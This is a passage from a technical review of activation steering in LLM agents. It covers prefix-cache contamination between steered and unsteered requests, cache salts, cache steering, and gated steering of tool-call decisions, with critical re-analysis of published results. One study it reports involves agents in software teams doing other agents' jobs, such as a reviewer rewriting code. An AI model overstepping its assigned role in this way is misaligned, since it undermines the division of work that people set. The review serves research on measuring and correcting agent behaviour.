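If a chat template deletes the agent's earlier reasoning, the program can't reuse the cache beyond position 600, and all 178 edits disappear.

### How prefix caching decides what to reuse

In a simple Hugging Face script, the researcher decides whether to keep the cache. In a server, this normally happens automatically. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server stores keys and values in blocks of a fixed number of tokens and gives each full block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from three things:

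- the hash of the block before it, which in turn depends on all earlier tokens
- the tokens in the block itself
- extra fields, such as the identity of a LoRA adapter, a hash of any image in the prompt, or a salt (a string the user can add to the request)

When a new request arrives, the server computes the hashes of its blocks and reuses stored blocks up to the first one that doesn't match. It never reuses a partly filled block. After a request ends, its blocks stay available until the server needs the memory, when it evicts the least recently used blocks first.

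With blocks of 16 tokens, the second prompt of the running example matches 43 full blocks from the first turn, or 688 tokens. The model processes the other 412. In the third turn, it reuses 1,168 tokens and processes the other 712.

The rule about full blocks also removes some of the steering. Tokens 689 to 699 were in a partly filled block, so the model recomputes them in the next prefill, when a decode-only hook is inactive. The same happens to tokens 1,169 to 1,179. This leaves 156 of the 178 edits. The loss is small here, but it always affects the end of a response, where an agent's tool call usually is.

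vLLM's documentation states that prefix caching "won't change model outputs". This is true of an ordinary model, apart from rounding, because the keys and values depend only on the weights and the tokens. A hook adds a further influence that the hash doesn't include, and that causes two failures.

### Reused tokens never reach a capture hook

Because a hook receives nothing for cached tokens, a capture hook gets 712 vectors in the third turn instead of 1,880. Row 0 of the tensor corresponds to position 1,169, so code that treats row numbers as positions will mislabel every vector.

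Within one episode, the missing vectors often don't matter, because the hook captured them when the model first processed those tokens. They are a bigger problem between episodes. Suppose a thousand episodes share the 480-token system prompt, which fills exactly 30 blocks. The first episode yields vectors for all 600 tokens of its first prompt, but as long as the blocks stay in the cache, each later episode yields only the last 120. An average over "the prompt" then covers different text in the first episode than in the others. If the researcher repeats the same task, each repeat may yield only eight vectors, because 592 of the 600 tokens fill 37 complete blocks.

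The model still computes activations for the last prompt token when prefix caching is on, because it needs them to get the logits for the first new token. A probe at that position therefore works with caching on.

vLLM's built-in capture feature avoids the gap, because the server manages its stored hidden states like the cache and can find both for a reused token. Schmitt-Ulms notes that older versions of Speculators, vLLM's library for training draft models, captured hidden states by patching the server and had to turn prefix caching off.

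LMCache, a library that stores key–value caches outside the GPU, takes a similar approach. According to LMCache's *Hidden states*, the library saves hidden states under the same token chunks as the cache and returns the longest unbroken prefix for which it has both. If one chunk near the start is missing, the library therefore returns none of the later ones. When it evicts a chunk's keys and values, it also evicts the hidden states. Researchers should check how many tokens they got back, because a cache hit doesn't guarantee a complete capture.

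### Steered blocks can reach unsteered requests

The second failure affects steering, and it is harder to notice because no data goes missing. The hash doesn't include the steering vector, so if a steered request processes the system prompt with the hook on, the server stores the altered keys and values under the same hash as the normal ones. An unsteered request with the same prompt can then reuse the altered ones.

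Cache reuse can bias an experiment whichever condition runs first. Suppose a researcher runs a task with steering at every position and then runs the baseline. The baseline reuses steered keys and values for 592 of the prompt's 600 tokens, so it isn't a true baseline. If she runs the baseline first, the steered run reuses unsteered keys and values for those 592 tokens, and the vector acts on only the remaining eight prompt tokens. Either order will usually make steering look weaker than it is.

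Reusing cached blocks can also distort comparisons between vectors or doses. In a test of several doses, every later run may reuse the prompt's blocks from the first dose, which flattens the dose curve. A random-direction control that reuses blocks made with the real vector may seem to work almost as well as that vector, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the direction doesn't matter.

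Steering only during decode leaves the first prompt unedited, but the cache from the steered run can affect later re-encoding. Suppose the researcher sends the 1,880-token transcript back to the same server with the hook off, to test the effect of the text alone. The server matches the tokens to cached blocks from the steered run, reuses those blocks, and processes only the last 712 tokens. The test therefore includes 156 edited tokens instead of the intended zero.

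vLLM already solves this problem for LoRA adapters, which also change keys and values. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that the server puts the adapter's internal ID into the hash by default, so that blocks from different adapters stay apart. The paper removes this separation for one kind of adapter whose prefill blocks are interchangeable with the base model's. The same reasoning applies to steering. Requests can safely share blocks that the hook did not affect, but altered blocks need an identifier of their own.

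Neither *vLLM-lens* nor IBM's documentation of vLLM Hook mentions prefix caching or salts. Both plugins allow different steering settings for each request on one server, which is exactly the situation in which blocks can mix. It is safest to assume that both failures are possible until a test rules them out. Three requests are enough, using a prompt of several hundred tokens that the server hasn't processed before:

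1. Send the prompt with a large steering vector at every position.
2. Send it again without the vector, and count the vectors that a capture hook receives.
3. Send it once more without the vector but with a new salt.

The outputs of the last two requests should match, apart from rounding. If they don't, the second request used steered blocks. If the hook received only a few vectors in step 2, it is missing reused tokens. Starting with an unsteered request would fill the cache with clean blocks and hide the contamination.

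### Salts, disabled caching and re-encoding

vLLM introduced salts for privacy. On a shared server, an attacker could measure how quickly a response starts and infer whether someone else had recently sent the same text. A request can therefore include a `cache_salt`:

```json
{
  "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "..."}],
  "cache_salt": "layer15-dose8-episode042"
}
```

The server adds this string to the hash of the first block. Each block's hash depends on the one before it, so the salt changes all of them, and only requests with the same salt can share blocks.

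How often the salt should change depends on the experiment. The table shows how many tokens the model processes in the three prefills of the running example, assuming blocks of 16 tokens and a system prompt that an earlier episode has already cached.

| Policy | Tokens in prefill | Steered and unsteered blocks | What a capture hook misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cache for everything | 1,244 | Can mix | The system prompt |
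| One salt per condition | 1,244 | Separate | The system prompt |
| One salt per episode | 1,724 | Separate | Nothing, counting all turns |
| A new salt for every call | 3,580 | Separate | Nothing |

One salt per condition is enough for studies that only steer, where a condition is a particular combination of steering vector, layer, dose and positions. The unsteered baseline needs a salt too. One salt per episode is a better default for studies that also capture activations, since it yields every activation vector at least once and the only extra computation is processing the system prompt again for each episode.

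Turning prefix caching off has the same effect as using a new salt for every call. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Will using Prefix Cache cause LLM to generate repetitive responses?*, the option is `--no-enable-prefix-caching`. This is simple and hard to get wrong, but it adds a lot of computation in long episodes. In the agent traces described at the start, the cache held 94 to 97 per cent of each turn's input, so without it the model would process roughly 17 to 33 times as many input tokens.

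Disabling cache reuse also changes the experiment. With a decode-only hook, the server then re-encodes the agent's past responses without steering, and the number of edited tokens at the start of the third response falls from 156 to zero. Turning caching off to prevent contamination may therefore weaken the steering. The hook can preserve the edits without relying on the cache by steering positions 601 to 699 and 1,101 to 1,179 during every prefill. This reproduces all 178 edits and is the easiest version for someone else to repeat, because it doesn't depend on block size or eviction.

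Eviction is another reason to prefer explicit positions when the server is busy. If a tool takes a long time to respond, the server may evict the episode's blocks and then re-encode the history. Two episodes in the same condition can then have different numbers of edited tokens because of other traffic on the machine. Recording how many prompt tokens came from the cache at every call shows when this happens.

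### Hook duration as an experimental factor

An edit can act both through an active hook and through the cache, so it is worth varying how long the hook stays active. Ferrara did this in his study of whether models can report changes to their own activations. In one condition, the hook stayed active while the model processed the question about the change. In the other, he removed the hook when the question began, so any effect had to persist from the earlier edit.

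The comparison is useful because an active hook also changes how the model encodes the question. The model might then answer "yes" because the question was distorted, without having any information about the earlier edit. Removing the hook before the model processes the question rules out that explanation.

In the two models for which Ferrara compared hook durations, reports were exactly at chance in both conditions, with only 12 and 10 usable pairs of steered and unsteered runs per condition. Reports also did not differ meaningfully from chance in a larger set of tests, with 1,113 pairs across three models, whether or not he removed the hook before the question.

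Ferrara's null result doesn't contradict the result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They injected meaningful concepts over 22 layers and measured small changes in probability, while Ferrara mostly altered individual sites and scored the model's stated answer. A plain question also got almost no response in the Pearson-Vogel experiment. Ferrara measured what models report, so his result doesn't show how much of the edit was still in the cache. He also never asked the question in a separate later turn, so his data can't show how quickly an edit fades over an episode.

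Agents need one more comparison, because steered text also persists. Suppose the hook is active in the first two turns and off in the third. The researcher can run the third turn in three ways and measure the rate $B$ of some behaviour:

$$\text{effect of the cache} = B_{\text{steered text, edited cache}} - B_{\text{steered text, clean cache}}$$

$$\text{effect of the text} = B_{\text{steered text, clean cache}} - B_{\text{unsteered text, clean cache}}$$

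Suppose the rate is 45 per cent with steered text and an edited cache, 30 per cent with steered text and a clean cache, and 20 per cent with unsteered text and a clean cache. The edited cache then accounts for 15 percentage points and the steered text for 10. The clean cache requires a new salt, for the reason given above. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the fourth combination, unsteered text with an edited cache, which shows whether the cache has an effect without support from the text.

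### Editing the cache on purpose

If edits persist in the cache, a researcher can also edit the cache directly. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edit the cache once, after prefill, and then let the model generate without any hook. Their main aim was to make small models reason step by step.

They built pairs of prompts that contained worked examples followed by a new question. In one prompt of each pair, the examples included reasoning written by GPT-4o, and in the other only the final answers. They captured the keys and values at the last prompt token in every layer and averaged the differences to get $S_\ell^k$ and $S_\ell^v$. For a new question, they changed the cache at one position in each layer $\ell$:

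$$K_\ell^* = K_\ell + c^k S_\ell^k, \qquad V_\ell^* = V_\ell + c^v S_\ell^v$$

After a 600-token prefill, the model has already computed the logits for the next token, so editing the cache at position 600 can't affect that token. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break. The model processes this token after the edit, so it attends to the altered position 600 when producing the first token of the response.

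They argue that this avoids the accumulation that makes ordinary steering at many layers unstable, because cached keys and values don't pass through any further layers. An edit in layer 5, for example, leaves the cached entries in layer 6 unchanged. This is right about the cached token, but their claim that it eliminates amplification goes too far. Each new token attends to the edited position in every layer, and those contributions add up in the new token's residual stream.

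Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks of maths, science and common sense, which makes 24 combinations. Their results are more mixed than their summary suggests:

| Compared with | Cache steering scored higher in |
|---|---|
| No steering, most probable token chosen | 20 of 24 |
| Ordinary activation steering, same decoding | 19 of 24 |
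| The instruction "Let's think step by step", same decoding | 13 of 24 |
| No steering, tokens sampled at random | 14 of 24 |

With sampling, cache steering was ahead in only one of six models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It performed about as well as the instruction, which is the most relevant comparison in practice, although Belitsky and colleagues tuned the steering settings for each combination. Results were better on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Steering raised its accuracy on part of a competition maths benchmark from 66.2 to 73.6 per cent, while the instruction lowered it to 62.7. On hard science questions, steering and the instruction both raised accuracy from 40.4 to 45.0 per cent.

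Cache steering has a clearer advantage in speed. On one H100 with a single request, generation took about 10 milliseconds per token with cache steering or no steering, and about 15 with ordinary steering. But cache steering made responses longer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average length rose from 156 tokens to 297, so a complete answer took nearly twice as long as without steering.

The method was robust to moderate changes in steering strength. In Llama 3.2 1B, on science questions, the best value coefficient was about 6. Above 8, accuracy fell below 52 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent without steering. Changing the key coefficient between 0 and 0.4 made little difference, which suggests that most of the effect comes from steering the values.

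*Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits only the values, on the grounds that adding vectors to keys is destructive in models that encode position by rotation. Cached keys still encode their position, so a key difference captured at position 200 points in the wrong direction when added at position 600. Belitsky and colleagues used small key coefficients, which may have limited this error.

Cache steering could suit agents because one edit would last as long as the cache does. However, its benchmarks consist of single questions, so nobody has shown that it works over many turns. The edit affects one position, which becomes a smaller part of the context with every tool result. The edit is lost whenever the harness rewrites the history before that point or the server evicts the block. Cache steering is also hard to apply in a fast server. A reply in another vLLM forum thread, *Exposing KV cache for recomposition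 / reuse beyond prefix caching?*, says that vLLM has no public interface for changing cache blocks. Anyone who modifies vLLM's internals to change a block has to give the edited block its own salt or copy, because other requests may be using the same block.

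## Steering tool decisions and choosing when to intervene

Whether an agent calls a tool often depends on the first token it writes after the prompt. Editing a single position might be enough to change that decision, but many steering methods edit hundreds, and each edit stays in the cache, where it can affect later turns. Researchers have therefore tried several schedules, from steering at every token to steering only when a classifier on the activations detects a problem.

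### How much each schedule edits

The table counts the positions steered over the whole running example, assuming that the program keeps its cache between turns.

| Schedule | Positions edited | Acts directly on the first token of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 1,999 | Yes |
| Generated tokens only | 297 | No |
| Once before each response | 3 | Yes |
| Once before a response, if a classifier fires | 0 to 3 | Yes, when it fires |

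Steering every token also changes the activations of the tool results, including those for an order number the agent has to copy into its next call. Steering only generated tokens avoids this, but it still affects every bracket, field name and value in the call. Both schedules steer more tokens than necessary if the aim is only to change whether the agent makes the call.

Steering once before each response is more targeted. REVEAL, Du and colleagues' method, adds its vector at the last prompt token, where the model predicts the first token of the response. This affects a tool call's arguments only indirectly, because later tokens attend to the edited position.

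These single edits still build up if the server reuses its cache, so the third response begins with three edited positions in its context instead of the one it would have with caching off.

A method can also steer only when a particular piece of text appears. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tell the model to begin every step with a heading such as "### Reasoning" or "### Code". They steer only at the `###`, just before the model chooses the next word. This keeps the edit close to the decision, but works only if the model follows the format.

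### Gates that switch steering on and off

A constant push towards tool calls also produces calls that nobody needs. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) dealt with the same problem in refusals, where ordinary steering made models refuse every instruction. Its method, Conditional Activation Steering, uses two vectors. A condition vector $c$ determines whether to steer, and a behaviour vector $v$ does the steering:

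$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s(h_{\text{prompt}}, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ measures how similar the prompt's activation is to the condition vector. The researcher sets the threshold $\theta$ and the direction of the comparison, which can also be "less than". If the condition holds, the method adds $v$ at the chosen layers in every pass.

The results are highly sensitive to these settings. The gate may miss a harmful request, or it may fire correctly but the behaviour vector may still not produce a refusal. Measuring how often the gate fires separately from what happens when it does helps tell these failures apart.

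The Activation Steering Adapter, or ASA, applies a gate to tool calls and can push in either direction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, read the residual stream at the last prompt token of one layer. A small classifier assigns the request to a domain $d$ (maths, code, search or translation), and a probe for that domain estimates the probability $p$ that the request needs a tool. The gate $g$ then has three settings:

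$$g = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } p > \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } p < 1-\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad h' = h + g\,\alpha\left(\hat v_d + \beta\,\hat v_{\text{global}}\right)$$

The vector $\hat v_d$ points towards tool use in that domain, $\hat v_{\text{global}}$ points towards tool use in general, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. With $\tau = 0.6$, ASA pushes towards a tool call when $p$ is above 0.6, pushes away from one when $p$ is below 0.4, and does nothing in between. It edits one position during prefill and makes no edits during decode.

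A gate can also scale the steering strength instead of switching steering on or off. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers at every decoding step and multiplies the vector by a detector's current probability that the agent is doing another agent's job. This avoids a hard threshold, but it also applies some steering to correct behaviour. If the detector gives 0.1 throughout a 100-token response, the agent is steered at a tenth of full strength at every step.

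### Why some gates need a second pass

A model computes its layers in order. Suppose a gate reads the output of layer 20, but the vector works best at layer 12. By the time the gate has its input, layers 13 to 20 have already run on the unedited activations, and their keys and values are in the cache. The model has to go back:

1. Run the prompt without steering and read layer 20 at the last prompt token.
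2. If the gate doesn't fire, generate the response from this first pass.
3. If it fires, discard the first pass and run the prompt again with the vector added at layer 12.
4. Generate the response from the second pass.

ASA avoids this because it reads and edits the same vector, so one hook can do both. Reading and editing in the same layer can still require two passes if the edit comes before the point the gate reads. For example, a gate that reads the layer's final output can't control an edit to the MLP output, because the layer has already added the MLP output to the residual stream. Chunked prefill causes a similar problem when the gate reads the last prompt token but the edit covers the whole prompt, because the early chunks have already passed through the model before the gate reads that token.

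Moving the edit to a layer after the gate would save the second pass, but layers that are good for detection may be poor for steering. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) found that its classifiers stayed about equally accurate across the middle layers while the effect of steering dropped sharply.

The extra computation is usually modest. If the gate fires on 20 per cent of prompts, average prefill rises by 20 per cent and decode takes as long as before. In a server with prefix caching, the second pass needs its own cache salt if the edit covers more than the last prompt token, because without one it would reuse unedited blocks from the first pass.

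When the model is about to form a heading, Chen and colleagues rerun only that decoding step with the steering hook switched on. This second pass takes much less compute because the model processes one token again instead of the whole prompt.

### How steering can spoil a tool call

Wang and colleagues tested ASA on single requests, counting a tool call whenever the output contained the marker that opens one. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and steered at layer 18. Their published rates match a test set of 96 requests that needed a tool and 96 that didn't, which gives these counts:

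| Dose | Needed calls made | Unneeded calls made | Calls with valid format | Calls with valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 of 96 | 14 of 96 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 19 of 96 | 13 of 96 | 94% | 93% |
| 2 | 32 of 96 | 9 of 96 | 89% | 88% |
| 3 | 35 of 96 | 10 of 96 | 86% | 85% |
| 4 | 34 of 96 | 5 of 96 | 88% | 87% |

At dose 4, the model made three times as many needed calls and about a third as many unneeded ones. Without the gate, the same dose produced 48 unneeded calls instead of 5. A random vector of equal length hardly changed the number of needed calls.

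The share of tool calls with a valid format fell from 100 to 88 per cent, although Wang and colleagues describe the calls' validity as stable. The share naming a valid tool fell further, from 24 of 25 calls without steering to 29 of 39 at dose 4.

Two explanations are plausible. The vector may promote a tool name as well as the decision to call, since every token of the call can attend to the edited position. Or the additional calls may come from requests for which this small model is bad at choosing a tool. Choosing the wrong domain is only part of the explanation, because when Wang and colleagues gave ASA the correct domain, 7 of 35 calls still did not name a valid tool.

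Even the best setting missed 62 of the 96 needed calls, although a probe at layer 18 separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999). Fine-tuning with LoRA scored slightly higher than ASA on F1, which combines missed and false calls (0.57 against 0.50), but it produced 44 unneeded calls. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ASA raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.80. That result is probably optimistic, because Wang and colleagues tried several doses and reported the best one for each domain.

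Chen and colleagues saw a worse failure when the model wrote its actions as JSON, a structured text format, instead of under headings. A vector built from JSON examples reduced tool use, but accuracy collapsed because the model wrote malformed output. Counting only tool calls would make this look like successful suppression. A better measure is the share of all requests that end in a parseable call to the right tool with the right arguments, or in a correct decision not to call one. A server that permits only valid JSON can prevent the formatting errors, but the model could still enter the wrong order number.

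### Flipping decisions that were wrong

The near-perfect performance of *ASA*'s probe may partly reflect easy examples, where the wording of the request makes the need for a tool obvious. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define that need more strictly. They ask a model each question ten times without tools, and count it as needing a tool for that question if it fails at least once. They then offer the model a calculator or a search tool and record whether it calls it.

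Across four models, the model either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it needed in 26.5 to 54 per cent of 4,000 arithmetic problems. The range was 31 to 42 per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes could often predict from the activations both whether a model needed a tool and whether it would call one. But at the last prompt token in late layers, the two probe directions were nearly perpendicular, so an activation could move far along the "needs a tool" direction without moving towards a call.

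For the steering test, Cheng and colleagues used the action probe's direction and took only decisions that were originally wrong. They pushed towards a call when the model had missed one and away from it when the call was unnecessary. After trying several strengths, they got these flip rates:

| Questions | Model | Unneeded calls suppressed | Missing calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% |
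| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 94.5% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 97.0% | 66.2% |

This is good evidence that the direction affects the decision, but it isn't a usable correction method, because the researchers knew the right answer and chose the sign of the vector accordingly. A vector that made the model call a tool every time would score 100 per cent in the last column, and its opposite would score 100 per cent in the column before it. On arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B missed 1,204 needed calls and correctly made no call on 2,042 other problems. If steering toward tool calls flipped all of these decisions, it would fix 1,204 and break 2,042. The steering test left out decisions that were already right and had no random-direction control.

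Cheng and colleagues got more practical evidence without steering, by using the probe for tool need as a gate that forced or blocked the token that opens a tool call. On held-out arithmetic problems, this cut mismatched decisions from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8 to 14.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, it cut them from 30.5 to 19.9 per cent for Qwen and from 28.7 to 15.9 per cent for Llama. These figures include any correct decisions that the gate made wrong. When a decision depends on one known token, controlling that token is a simple baseline that any steering method should have to beat.

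### Leaving a wrong action is not reaching the right one

When a model has only two options, abandoning the wrong one means choosing the right one, but real agents have more than two. When2Call, a benchmark of tool decisions, has four: call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly, or decline because the available tools can't do the job.

Suppose the right action is to decline, but the model gives a probability of 50 per cent to a tool call, 30 to asking for information, 15 to declining and 5 to answering. A vector that only suppresses the tool call leaves the other three in the same proportions. Their shares rise to 60, 30 and 10 per cent, so the model now asks an unnecessary question instead of declining.

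Li and Li built SAKIKO, a method for steering and checking tool decisions, around this problem. They define an error type as a pair, the right action and the wrong one the model chose instead. SAKIKO treats each type separately:

1. Run the unsteered model on 2,556 training questions and find the common error types.
2. Build a steering vector for each type, and train a linear classifier to recognise the types from the last prompt token.
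3. For a new question, run one pass and read the classifier. If its confidence is below a threshold chosen on validation data, keep the original decision.
4. Otherwise run a second pass, adding the vector for that error type to one layer's MLP output at every position.
5. Record which of the four actions the model now prefers.

One vector for all tool errors would mix different problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for the three main error types overlapped only partly, with cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.71.

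Li and Li count five outcomes. Of $N$ errors of one type, $S$ stay as they were, $A$ arrive at the right action and $O$ move to another wrong one. Of the correct decisions on which the gate fires, $R$ remain right and $B$ break. The usual net gain, $A - B$, ignores $O$ altogether. They therefore add two measures:

$$\text{target-hit rate} = \frac{A}{A+O}, \qquad \text{target gain} = \frac{A-O}{N}$$

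### What SAKIKO found in seven models

Li and Li tested seven models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. In an earlier set of experiments, they steered four of the models against three error types. For the other three models, they used only one error type, calling a tool when the model should have declined, and fixed every vector, threshold and dose before opening the test data.

In the earlier set, steering Qwen2.5-7B corrected 92 decisions and made 13 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 79 on 548 test questions. Ten random vectors of the same size gained 25 on average and 50 at most, and the reversed vector gained 16. The direction therefore mattered, although steering in a random direction also helped on average.

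Phi-3.5-mini looks nearly as good by net gain, at 55 compared with 14 for a random vector, 3 for the right vector at the wrong layer, and a loss of 17 for vectors meant for other error types. The full count is much less encouraging:

| Decisions on which the gate fired | Outcome | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 200 errors | Reached the right action | 107 |
| | Moved to another wrong action | 46 |
| | Did not change | 47 |
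| 93 correct decisions | Broke | 52 |
| | Remained right | 41 |

When the gate fired, steering fixed 54 per cent of the errors and broke 56 per cent of the correct decisions. This produced a net gain only because the gate fired on about twice as many errors as correct decisions. Raising the threshold to 0.9 didn't help, and steering still broke more than half of the correct decisions on which the gate fired.

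The result therefore depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong without steering. Phi-3.5-mini got only 264 of the 548 questions right on its own. If the gate and the vector fixed and broke decisions at the same rates on a set of 1,000, of which 900 were already right, they would fix about 38 and break about 177.

In an example from Li and Li, the same change in behavior has three different results. Steering makes the model ask the user for information instead of calling a flight-search tool. If the user never gave a departure city, asking is correct. If the user wants a flight's status, which the tool can't provide, the model should have declined, so steering replaces one error with another. If the request was complete, steering replaces a correct call with an unnecessary question.

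In some models, the effect of steering wasn't specific to the real vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the real one. In Mistral-7B, the real vector gained 12 decisions, while the reversed vector gained 19 and random vectors gained 29 on average.

The three models with settings fixed in advance had the strictest control, 59 random directions each:

| Model | Errors | Left the wrong action | Reached the right one | Target-hit rate | Most reached with a random vector |
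|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 52 | 38 | 73% | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 64 | 37 | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96 | 27 | 17 | 63% | 0 |

None of the random vectors matched the real one on target gain, which gives a p-value of 1/60 (0.017) in each model. This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but weaker evidence that steering repairs decisions, because 27 of the 64 decisions it changed in Qwen3-4B switched to another wrong action.

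Li and Li set conditions in advance, including that the 95 per cent interval for the target-hit rate lie above 50 per cent. Only Qwen3-8B passed, with an interval of 60 to 85 per cent. For the other two models, the intervals for target gain also included zero. An eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not reach the steering stage because it had only 29 of the 30 correct reference cases required.

The result for Qwen3-8B has two weaknesses. Steering broke no correct decisions, but the gate fired on only six of them, so the true rate of breakage when it fires on a correct decision could be as high as 39 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take at least 59 such decisions with none broken. Li and Li also tried changing the output scores directly instead of the activations, which corrected 37 decisions, compared with 38 for steering. Steering led to a different wrong action in fewer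 cases, 14 against 21, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

All these results concern a single decision made before any tool runs. Li and Li scored the four actions from the model's probabilities instead of letting it write a response, so their results don't cover malformed calls or wrong arguments. The labels in When2Call are also synthetic. In a separate test on MetaTool, where the only choice is whether to call a tool, Qwen2.5-7B had average net gains of 8.6 for premature calls and 13.0 for missing ones. With only two options, any changed decision must switch to the other one, so this test can't show which action a realistic agent would switch to.

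### Steering over several executed steps

When the tools run, steering also affects what the agent reads next, and the natural measure is whether the agent completes the task. Chen and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model reasoned, used tools and read the results until it gave a final answer. The tasks covered maths, questions about current facts, and vague requests where the agent needed to ask the user for details.

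Each vector is the average activation at the `###` before "Reasoning" minus the average at the `###` before a tool heading. GPT-4o wrote the 20 example conversations used for each domain. The marker is the same in both groups, and the model hasn't yet processed the next word, so the vector reflects the context that leads to one heading or the other. Adding it should make a tool call less likely.

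| Model | Maths: calls per question | Maths: accuracy | Current facts: calls per question | Current facts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3 → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49 → 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0 → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56 → 45% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0 → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59 → 47% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0 → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62 → 49% |
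| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5 → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63 → 49% |

In maths, steering removed most tool calls but lowered scores by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points in four models and 10.6 in Mistral-Small. Chen and colleagues conclude that many of the calls were redundant, which seems fair for all but Mistral-Small. On vague requests, steering reduced the average number of questions Llama 3.1 8B asked the user from 3.8 to 1.3, and its main score for recovering missing details fell from 55 to 16.

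The drop in accuracy on current facts is harder to attribute to fewer tool calls, because Mistral-Nemo made as many calls as before and still lost 12 points. The opposite edit, which removes the vector's direction from the activation, increased tool use in all five models but lowered accuracy on current facts by 9 to 15 points. Since both edits reduced accuracy about equally, part of the loss probably comes from disturbing the model or from a difference in prompts. The unsteered baseline seems to use the benchmark's own tool prompt, while the steered runs need one that enforces headings.

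The vector does more than suppress one word. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector built from actions written under headings still removed 64 per cent of maths tool calls when the model wrote its actions in JSON, with almost no change in accuracy. A vector built from JSON actions removed only 15.5 per cent when the model used headings. These checks cover one model and one domain, so a vector built for one agent's format needs testing before it is used with another format.

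Chen and colleagues also compared ways of finding a direction in Llama 3.1 70B. A linear probe separated "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings perfectly on validation data (AUROC 1.000). On held-out maths problems, steering along the probe's direction left 1.24 calls per question, while steering along the difference in means left 0.24. This is direct evidence that the best direction for detecting a tool decision can be a poor one for changing it.

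REVEAL had a broader aim than changing the number of calls. Du and colleagues wanted to transfer experience from a stronger agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, to smaller open models without training them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task four times. For tasks with both successes and failures, Du and colleagues replayed the text through the smaller model and matched similar steps from a successful and a failed attempt. For each step they computed

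$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_{\text{first}} + h_{\text{last}}\right) - h_{\text{prompt}}$$

where the three activations come from the response's first and last content tokens and from the last prompt token. The steering vector is the average difference in $r$ between successful and failed steps, scaled to length 1. During a task, REVEAL adds it once before every response at a dose of 0.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The second benchmark was 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with tools.

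| Model | Terminal-Bench: unsteered | With a written instruction | With REVEAL | Humanity's Last Exam: unsteered | With a written instruction | With REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30 of 89 | 31 | 35 | 18.0% | 20.8% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18 of 89 | 13 | 23 | 22.4% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 89 | 6 | 9 | 7.8% | 8.2% | 12.0% |

REVEAL came first in all six comparisons, which is more convincing than any single result. A gain of five tasks out of 89 is 5.6 percentage points, less than the standard error of the difference, which would be about 7 points if the two runs were independent. Qwen3.6-27B completed 35 tasks with REVEAL and 32 with fine-tuning on the same 124 trajectories, and REVEAL used 36 per cent fewer input tokens. With a simpler vector, built without matching individual steps, the three models completed 32, 22 and 6 tasks, so the matching added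 only one to three.

The main weakness is that the vectors were built from trajectories on the benchmark tasks themselves. On Terminal-Bench, these trajectories came from 33 of the 89 tasks, so the vector may contain information specific to those tasks, and nobody has yet tested it on new ones. Comparing results on the 33 tasks with results on the other 56 would be an easy first check. The baselines also didn't include a random vector.

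Yang and colleagues steered teams of agents that write software together, to keep them from doing one another's jobs, as when a reviewer starts rewriting the code. They built the vectors and detectors on one dataset and tested them on 1,200 tasks from another. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of tasks in which an agent did another's job fell from 42.7 to 7.8 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent after fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B in a different system, it fell from 25.3 to 7.8 per cent. The teams also finished 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, and their quality scores rose by 10 to 11 per cent. This is the best evidence here that steering at every decoding step can work through a long task, but the study tested whether agents stay in their roles, so it is little evidence about how they choose tools. The comparison methods were prompting, regeneration and fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much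 of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

### Steering against poisoned tool descriptions

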